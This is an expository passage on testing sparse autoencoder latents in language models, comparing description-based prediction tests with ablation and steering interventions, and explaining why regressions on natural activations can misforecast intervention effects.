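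Researchers can run an interchange in both directions. To test sufficiency, they start with a text in which the relevant information is missing or wrong, insert the latents' values from the correct text, and check whether the model now gives the right answer. To test necessity, they start with the correct text, insert the latents' values from the other text, and check whether the model stops giving the right answer.

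Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, apply the same distinction to a whole dictionary. For sufficiency, they replace an activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and measure how well the model still does its task. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average activation plus the error:

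$$h' = \bar{h} + (h - \hat{h})$$

If the model then does as badly as it would with $\bar{h}$ alone, the error held nothing that it needed.

In the two-number example, suppose the average activation is $(1, 1)$, which has a score of 0. The reconstruction has a score of 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the original activation, so it is 90% sufficient. The average plus the error is $(1.1, 0.9)$, which has a score of 0.2. Removing the reconstruction therefore lowers the score by 1.8, which is 90% of the drop from replacing the whole activation with its average.

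Makelov and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct answer is "Mary". To learn what a good dictionary could achieve, they built one by hand from three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and the order of the names. The dictionary had a direction for each value of an attribute, equal to the average activation for that value minus the overall average. To change an attribute, they replaced the direction for its current value with the direction for the desired one. More than 80% of the time, this edit led the model to the same answer as inserting the whole activation from a prompt with the desired attribute.

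The SAEs did worse. In SAEs trained on the task prompts, changing up to six latents could control the order of the names and, to a small extent, which name the model should give as its answer. In SAEs trained on general web text, it often took 32 or more changes to produce a noticeable effect, and these sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task prompts with decoder directions fixed at random, and these did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. They hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might have improved the results. But the handmade dictionary shows that directions which control this task exist, and the SAEs trained on web text largely did not provide them.

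### Ablating sets of latents

Marks and colleagues looked for the set of latents behind a whole behaviour, and called this set a sparse feature circuit. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and treated each latent, and each SAE's error, as a node. They estimated every node's effect from gradients, which is much faster than ablating the nodes one at a time, and kept the nodes with the largest estimates.

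To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model, $m(C)$ is its preference with only the circuit working, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its preference with every node set to its average. If these are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is $(2.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5)$, or 80%. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, the researchers ablated the circuit and left everything else working.

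On sentences held out from the search, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance in choosing verbs. When neurons were used instead of latents, about 1,500 were needed to account for half of the performance. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

The comparison favours the latents because some of those nodes are error terms, each a whole vector that may contain many kinds of information. Marks and colleagues say it isn't fair to count one as equal to a neuron. Removing the errors from the model's running state also severely disrupted its performance, so the circuit depends partly on information the dictionary doesn't capture. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since earlier latents tend to respond to particular words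 that may not appear in the held-out sentences.

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues chose which latents to ablate based on their meanings. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. They then found a circuit of 67 latents, inspected the texts that activated each latent and the words it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession.

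On a balanced set of biographies, ablating these 55 latents raised the classifier's accuracy for profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the ablation and 54.0% of the time after it, which is close to chance. The result supports the interpretations of these latents as a group, because badly wrong interpretations would have led Marks and colleagues to ablate the wrong latents. It can't show that each of the 55 judgements was right.

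### Replacing the whole activation

A researcher can also replace an activation with its full reconstruction and run the rest of the model on ordinary text. This broader version of the sufficiency test by Makelov and colleagues shows how much the model's general performance depends on the reconstruction error.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this at eight layers of Llama-3-8B, one at a time. The model's top choice for the next token matched the original model's 0.8% of the time after the replacement at layer 4, and 67% of the time after the replacement at layer 30, close to the output. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 12.1 bits at layer 4 and 1.1 bits at layer 30. The model's average loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the actual next token, rose from 5.3 bits to 15.7 bits at layer 4 and to 6.2 bits at layer 30. Guessing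 at random from the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 17 bits.

Errors at early layers could do more harm because the reconstruction is worse there or because more layers follow. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also measured the damage immediately after the replacement and a few layers later. The reconstructions were less accurate at early layers, and the following layers amplified their errors more. The test may have caused some of the damage because it kept only a fixed number of the largest latents, even for SAEs that might have been trained with a different rule.

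At a layer like layer 4, an ablation that dropped the error would mostly measure the effect of losing the error. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but the error may carry the same information as the ablated latent and make that latent look unnecessary. This is probably a more serious problem in some models than in others. In GPT-2 small, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found much smaller differences between layers, so a researcher can't assume that an early layer will be harder to reconstruct than a late one.

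## Do latents that pass the prediction test also pass the intervention test?

A latent's encoder weights and decoder direction are separate parameters, so a description of the texts that activate a latent can be accurate regardless of how the latent affects the output. Researchers who compared the results of the two tests found that they were only loosely related. This is partly because some of the descriptions were wrong.

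### Scoring a description

The standard way to describe latents and score the descriptions comes from earlier work on neurons by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. For each neuron of GPT-2 XL, the procedure was:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
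3. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token of some evaluation texts.
4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones.

The correlation is the description's score. It needs no noise ceiling because a neuron in a language model has the same activation every time the model processes the same text.

OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that combine several neurons and are easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718 in that layer. The search adjusted each direction to raise its own score, so it shows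 that the layer contains directions people can describe, but not that the network uses them.

Bills and colleagues defined a second score that involves an intervention. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how far the model's output moved, compared with how far it moved when they replaced the activations with their average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{pred}}(x)\,\|\,m(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}}(x)\,\|\,m(x))\right]}$$

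Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $m_{\text{pred}}(x)$ and $m_{\text{mean}}(x)$ are its outputs after the two replacements, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the predicted activations change the output by an average JSD of 0.002 and the mean activation changes it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

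Despite the intervention, the ablation score still tests the response claim. It gives more weight to prediction errors that matter to the output, but it doesn't check how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" could get a perfect ablation score in either case.

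Researchers later applied the method to latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that Templeton and colleagues used a similar approach on Claude. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for dictionaries, has a simpler version in which the judge predicts only whether the latent fires somewhere in a passage. The score is the share of passages the judge gets right, and a latent's weakest firing counts the same as its strongest.

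### Errors that a high score can hide

The choice of evaluation texts can make a wrong description look right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten passages, five on which it fired very strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" would reveal the error, and such a passage can only be among the five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding the error is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues similarly criticize studies in which people judge the descriptions, because these studies typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

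Huang and colleagues therefore built test texts from the descriptions. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for texts on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

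Huang and colleagues found that, on average, the neurons fired on 64% of the texts their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons. A neuron described as firing on "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday evenings but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

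The recall test was a little strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had said only that the best descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The precision is harder to excuse, because the neurons didn't fire even weakly on 36% of the texts that their descriptions covered. Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score didn't indicate a more accurate description. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and the original score may be more informative over the full range.

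Latents can also miss texts they should fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without using descriptions, so a bad description couldn't explain a miss. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten new ones like them. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", the new texts included a list of ingredients for sorbet and a birthday party with a watermelon-eating competition. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires.

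Of 1,347 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. This is a small share, although Tian and colleagues write that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. The true share may be higher, because they had excluded about four fifths of the latents they sampled. Some of these fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and others often stopped firing when the examples were shortened, so the remaining latents were probably simpler than average.

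The new texts were good imitations. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. Training rewards a dictionary for using few latents at once, so a latent for mathematics may stay inactive whenever a more specific latent for algebra fires. Switching off the inactive mathematics latent on a page of algebra would then change nothing, even if the model was relying heavily on the page being about mathematics. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, even though earlier work had found their latents easier to describe.

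### Neurons chosen by description and by response

Huang and colleagues then tested whether descriptions can be used to find the neurons that affect an answer. They picked common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and gave GPT-2 XL tasks that depend on them. For locations, one prompt was "The capital of Canada is". They set a group of neurons to the values those neurons take when the prompt names another country, and checked whether the model now output that country's capital. They scored the results by interchange intervention accuracy.

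They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, so they changed groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a layer up to the whole layer. They ranked the neurons by how confidently the descriptions linked them to the concept, by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens, or at random. Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks, but better on numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% that followed the tokens most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

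The neurons chosen by activation succeeded even though those chosen by description did poorly, which suggests that neurons that respond to a concept do influence what the model does with it. The descriptions seem to have failed largely because they picked the wrong neurons, which Huang and colleagues consider unsurprising given the low precision and recall. The results for the 300 neurons from the earlier test don't show whether neurons that pass the prediction test also pass the intervention test, because the intervention experiment ranked whole layers and didn't compare the two results neuron by neuron.

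The comparison also favoured ranking by activation because that ranking used the tokens in the test prompts. The clearest effects were in the first layer, which is closest to the input. Changing the neurons there that respond to "Canada" is close to changing the word in the prompt, so a neuron could hardly respond to the word without also affecting the answer. In the middle and later layers, changing the answers required changing several whole layers at once.

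### Description scores and steering in dictionaries

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ran both tests on latents. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. In each SAE they scored the descriptions of 1,000 latents with the method from SAEBench, then steered the model with 100 of them. A judge gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the latent's concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that does badly on one of them scores low overall.

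Dictionaries with better descriptions tended to steer slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of dictionaries, the one with better descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest dictionaries, which use about 50 latents per token, but dictionaries that use 520 or more showed no sign of a positive relationship.

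Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These latents steered much better, and the correlation with description scores fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the most effective latents, being easy to describe is at best irrelevant. This conclusion may be too strong, because the analysis compared description scores with how much selection improved steering, and a dictionary that already steered well had less room to improve.

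These correlations compare whole dictionaries, and the pattern could differ across individual latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* for a weak negative correlation between how well a description scores and the latent's causal role. In their own study, they give each latent one score for its input and one for its output.

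Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's final output matrix, as if no layers came in between. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues steer strongly with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. The score is

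$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the rise in the token's probability.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on words like "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

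Across 6,800 latents in two sizes of Gemma 2, few had high values of both scores.

Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both. The exceptions often promoted words that go with their trigger. For instance, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

These scores don't show that latents with predictable responses fail the intervention test. The input score measures whether the tokens that make a latent fire are the same ones that its decoder direction promotes, rather than how predictable the latent is. A latent that fired reliably on words that come just before "hair" would have an input score of zero, though a short description could predict its responses perfectly. The output score counts only a direct push towards the listed tokens, so a latent that works through later layers may score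 low and still affect the model's output.

The output score did help to choose latents for steering. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, the benchmark behind the steering score above, using a larger version of Gemma 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, new run without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
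| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents steer about three times as well as in the original result, but much of that gain appeared before filtering, perhaps because the new run used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Within the new run, filtering raised the score over the unfiltered latents by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Prompting the model to mention the concept still worked about twice as well as steering with the filtered latents. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the prompting average covers all concepts.

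### Latents that fire without acting

A latent that fires strongly on a text needn't have much influence on the answer. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared the most active latents with the most influential ones in Gemma 2 9B, on reading questions that the model had answered correctly. They estimated the influence of latent $j$ as

$$g_j \approx \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}\, z_j$$

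where $z_j$ is its activation and the derivative measures how quickly the model's score for its answer, $p$, changes with that activation. A latent with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 has an influence of 0.1. One with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.2 has an influence of 0.4, though it fires only a fifth as strongly.

After Shu and colleagues removed the 10 most active latents, the model still gave exactly the right answer to 91.8% of the questions, compared with 51.2% after they removed the 10 most influential ones. Removing the influential latents was certain to do more harm, because Shu and colleagues had ranked them by their effect on the same answers. The 91.8% is surprising because it shows how little the most active latents mattered. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap for latents chosen by a statistical score, which typically implied steering effects over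 100 times larger than the real ones.

Influential latents weren't much better than the most active latents at getting the model to give a different answer. Shu and colleagues replaced the influential latents with latents from another question about the same passage, to make the model answer that question instead. This worked at most 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they replaced the most active ones.

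In an ordinary language model, nobody knows for certain what the latents should represent. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this difficulty by training small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, as in "+ 3 4". To know when an expression is complete, the model has to track how many parts are still missing, such as one after "+ 3".

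Menon and colleagues found a latent that fires when an expression is missing exactly one part. Its activation had a correlation of 0.97 with that description. They then held the latent at its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, it should have stopped too early or too late. In the examples they give, which needed one to eight more parts, the model always supplied the right number. In a simple version of English, a latent for adjectives had a correlation of 0.985 with its description, but holding it at eleven different values had almost no effect on the words the model produced.

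These are the clearest cases of latents that pass one test and fail the other. The model almost certainly still keeps count somehow, since over 99% of what it writes is valid. Other latents may carry the same information, or this latent may be a by-product of the mechanism that actually does the counting. The models are also tiny, with only two layers, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in large language models.

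Menon and colleagues could produce latents with predictable effects by changing how they trained the dictionary. They blended the latents $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two tokens from the same sequence, and penalised the dictionary if the model's output wasn't the same blend of the two original outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}} = \left\lVert g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - \left(\lambda g(z_1) + (1-\lambda) g(z_2)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

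Here $g$ turns latents into the model's output and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this penalty, the latent for adjectives did affect the output. Raising it made nouns more likely, as it should, since only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. But once the mix of words had shifted noticeably, far fewer sentences were grammatical. The method also found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which have the same possible successors wherever they appear. It found none in the arithmetic language, where what comes next depends on everything before it.

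### Latents with the same activations and different effects

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show mathematically why activations can't determine effects. They compare two latents in three ways: by their decoder directions, by their activations across texts, and by the changes in output when each is removed. If the effects are small and the later layers respond in the same way on every text, the similarity between the effects of latents $j$ and $k$ is

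$$s_{\text{effect}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations, from 0 to 1, and the matrix $J$ converts a small change in the layer into a change in the output.

Suppose a layer has two numbers and the rest of the model uses only the second. Two latents have decoder directions proportional to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the latents always fire together with equal strength, any description predicts both equally well, no matter how much text the prediction test uses. But one latent raises the output and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the similarity of their effects is −1.

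The formula also implies that the effects of two latents can't be more alike than their activations, since a cosine is never larger than 1. A latent contributes nothing on texts where it doesn't fire, so two latents that fire on different texts can't have the same effects. A researcher can thus use an accurate description to predict where removing a latent could matter, but not what removing it would do.

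Suvorikova and colleagues prove that such pairs can exist but do not show that they are common. Their main experiments compare latents only by their activations. There is some evidence that real interventions can be surprising in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites earlier studies in which steering a latent had effects that its activating texts did not suggest. It also cites others in which steering sometimes pushed the output in the opposite direction from what was intended.

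### Defect or division of labour?

A latent can be useful even when its effect differs from what makes it fire. For example, a neuron might fire on full stops and make capital letters more likely. If someone labelled it "full stops" and expected steering to produce more of them, the neuron would fail the test only because the prediction was wrong. Similarly, the adjective latent should produce nouns.

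A network has to process its input before it can produce an output, so one would expect early latents to detect properties of the input and late ones to affect the output. The scores from Arad and colleagues fit this pattern, as do the ablations by Cho and colleagues, which lowered a word's logit much more in late layers but caused more disruption inside the network in early ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a similar progression among latents that fire on a large share of tokens. These latents tend to track structure in early layers and meaning in middle layers, and in the last layers they mostly send signals to the output.

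Some latents may do neither job in a way that a list of words would show. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes two ways a latent can affect how attention moves information between positions in a text. It can change which other positions a given position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such a latent could be essential to an answer without matching any token in the model's input or output, which may be why so many latents in the middle layers scored low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures.

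Division of labour can't explain every mismatch, though. When a latent for mathematics misses algebra because another latent has absorbed it, the gap comes from how the dictionary was trained. The latent that fires when one part of an expression is missing is harder to classify. It sits after the first of the model's two layers, so any effect it had would have to appear in the output after one more layer, and none did. It can't be an early detector whose effects appear only several layers later, but the model may have a spare copy of the same information.

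In a deeper model, a researcher could tell a detector from a by-product by changing the latent and looking at the layers that follow. If the latent is a detector, later latents that depend on the same property should change, and so should the answers to questions that require it. Arad and colleagues measured only the final output on a neutral prompt that does not call for the word "primary", so their latent for that word could be either a detector or a by-product.

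## Why can data from natural inputs leave an intervention's effect undetermined?

Suppose two quantities inside a network, $x_1$ and $x_2$, take the same value on every natural input, and the output depends only on $x_2$. A researcher who regresses the output on $x_1$ gets a slope of 1 and perfect predictions, including on held-out inputs. Changing $x_1$ alone has no effect on the output, even though the slope suggests that raising $x_1$ by 1 would raise the output by 1.

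The data don't even favour the true account over its rivals. For any number $t$, the function

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

gives the same output as $x_2$ on every natural input, because the bracket is always zero. But if $F_t$ were the true function, raising $x_1$ alone by 1 would change the output by $t$. With $t = 1$ the output depends only on $x_1$, and with $t = -5$ it falls by 5. Collecting more natural inputs can't settle the matter, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ on any of them.

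The example of the two equal quantities comes from Guo and colleagues, who proved that the same ambiguity arises much more generally. Their theory explains why the two tests can give different results. Experiments had already shown that this can happen, both for latents and for classifiers that extract information from activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) discusses these classifiers.

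### The first-order effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues describe an intervention as an edit $\Delta(h)$ that the researcher adds to the activation $h$. Here $h$ includes the activations at every token after the first. Steering adds the same edit on every prompt, while the edit in an ablation depends on how strongly the latent fires. The output $F(h)$ is the log-probability of the correct answer. The first-order effect of the intervention is the average, over prompts, of the edit times the gradient:

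$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla F(h)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists how quickly the output changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient on one prompt is $(0.2, -0.1)$ and the edit is $(3, 1)$, the edit's first-order effect is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this calculation as a fast way to estimate the effect of copying activations from one prompt into another. Measuring these effects directly takes one run for every activation replaced. The gradient method estimates them all from two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation used in training to adjust a network's weights). For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold when measuring the effect of every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) separately at every token. Marks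 and colleagues used similar gradient estimates to find their circuits. Nanda recommends using the estimates to find candidates, then checking those candidates with real interventions.

### Directions that natural inputs never explore

The general proof adds a term to the output function that is zero on all observed activations, as $t(x_1 - x_2)$ was in the example. Take the differences between observed activations, and let $V$ be the set of all directions that combinations of these differences can produce. Now choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to everything in $V$, pick one observed activation $h_1$, and define

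$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta\cdot(h - h_1)$$

For any observed $h$, the difference $h - h_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. Correlations, significance tests and regression slopes are therefore the same for both. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ is $\nabla F + \zeta$ everywhere, which changes the first-order effect from $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha + \bar{u}\cdot\zeta$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If $\bar{u}$ has any part outside $V$, call that part $\bar{u}_\perp$ and set $\zeta = t\,\bar{u}_\perp$. The effect becomes $\alpha + t\lVert\bar{u}_\perp\rVert^2$, which takes every value, positive and negative, as $t$ varies. The average effect of making the edit in full shifts by the same amount, so the ambiguity isn't confined to small edits.

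The proof assumes that if the researcher considers a function $F$ possible, then $F$ plus any affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) is possible too. Requiring the function to be smooth doesn't remove the ambiguity, because adding an affine function makes it no less smooth. A stronger restriction would remove it. For example, $\zeta$ would have to be zero if the researcher knew that the network is unaffected by changes in any direction that natural inputs leave unexplored, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

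How often the condition holds depends on how much data the researcher has. Activations from $n$ prompts can vary along at most $n - 1$ independent directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, while a single token's activation in their models has between 768 and 4,096 numbers. About 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions along which a group's activations varied.

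That figure depends heavily on the small size of the groups. With millions of texts, the activations at a given token would probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so $V$ would be the whole space and the proof would no longer apply. Even then, the data could provide very little information about directions in which activations hardly vary. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about what observation can guarantee, and it doesn't show that large datasets are useless for predicting interventions.

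It also doesn't limit someone who has the network itself. The network is one fixed function, and its gradient gives the slope in every direction, including those not covered by any prompt. A neuroscientist can't compute such a gradient for a brain.

Conversely, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that an intervention's effect doesn't determine which direction produced it, because, for small edits, adding any direction that later layers are insensitive to leaves the output unchanged.

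### Three reasons the regression can be wrong

To compare observation with intervention on one scale, Guo and colleagues turn a regression into a forecast. For each latent, they compute a score, which measures how far the activation at the prompt's last token points along the latent's decoder direction. They regress the output on this score and multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score. Call the resulting forecast $\rho$. It differs from the first-order effect by exactly three terms:

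$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v\cdot\gamma)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted quantities}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta(h) - \bar{u})\cdot(\nabla F(h) - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{varying edits}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average gradient, and $v$ is the change in the whole activation that typically accompanies such a change in the score on natural inputs. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column below shows the average change in the output after the full edit.

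| Source of the gap | Natural inputs and output | Edit | Forecast $\rho$ | First-order effect $\alpha$ | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | $x$ is −1 or 1, output $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted quantity | $x_1 = x_2$, output $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying edit | $x$ is 0 or 2, output $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first example, the regression line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The curvature term disappears if the output is a linear function of the activation, or if the activations are normally distributed in all directions. The activations of sparse latents are far from normal because they are mostly zero.

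The second term arises because the regression includes the effect of everything that usually changes along with the score, while the edit changes only one thing. When $x_1$ rises by 1 on natural inputs, $x_2$ also rises by 1, so $v$ is $(1, 1)$. The edit is $(1, 0)$, which leaves out the change in $x_2$ that the output depends on.

The third term matters for ablation because ablation removes the most where the latent fires most strongly, and the output may be especially sensitive on those same prompts. In the third example, the edits on the two inputs are 0 and −2, and the corresponding gradients are 0 and 1. The products average −1, but the average edit times the average gradient is only −0.5. Steering has no such term because its edit is the same on every input.

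The third example also shows why other estimates shouldn't be judged against the first-order effect. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one input and changes nothing on the other, so the full effect is −0.5 on average. The regression estimate is correct, while the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the second problem earlier, in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. Someone who assumed that channels with large weights contain the brain signal would wrongly conclude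 that the second channel does.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each channel a pattern. Here the filter is $(1, -1)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$. In a second example, a classifier gives the channel without the signal twice the weight of the channel with it, because doing so cancels noise that the channels share. If $w$ is the filter and $\hat{s} = w\cdot x$ is the signal it extracts from the channels $x$, the pattern is

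$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

This is the same formula that gives $v$ for an edit that raises a latent's score by 1. The decoder direction Guo and colleagues use to read the score is a filter, and $v$ is its pattern. On natural inputs, a change in the score comes with a change along the pattern, so the regression slope reflects how the output changes when the activation moves along the pattern. Steering moves the activation only along the filter. The two forecasts agree only if the filter and the pattern coincide, or if the output doesn't depend on the difference between them.

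Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut and may remove the wrong tissue. Converting the weights from a filter to a pattern would show the surgeon where the signal appears, but not whether the tissue there causes the function.

### The size of the gap in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving a word's antonym and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 other prompts to measure effects. They chose the latents by the same statistical score as in the Turkey example.

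The comparisons within each task covered only prompts with the same answer and the same length. In a regression on all of a task's prompts, differences between answers and lengths made up 63% to 82% of the typical slope, depending on the model, so the slope was weak evidence of what the latent does for any one answer.

For steering, the median first-order effect was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the regression slope in the four models. Sampling error could make this ratio small by inflating the slopes, so Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the slopes differed from the first-order effects only by sampling error. The median ratio would then have been between 6.7% and 22.6%. In every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were larger than the real one.

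The regression was bound to do badly here, because its slope reflects everything that varies with the latent between prompts, while steering changes one direction at one token. Researchers are more likely to use such statistics to rank latents than to predict the size of an effect, but the statistics ranked latents poorly too. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each ranking's top latent was the one with the largest steering response per unit of edit. When they steered by an amount equal to each latent's maximum activation, the gradient picked the right latent in 16 cases, the selection statistic in 3 and the regression slope in 1, compared with an average of 3.3 for random choice. The gradient had an advantage because it was computed on the same prompts as the steering results.

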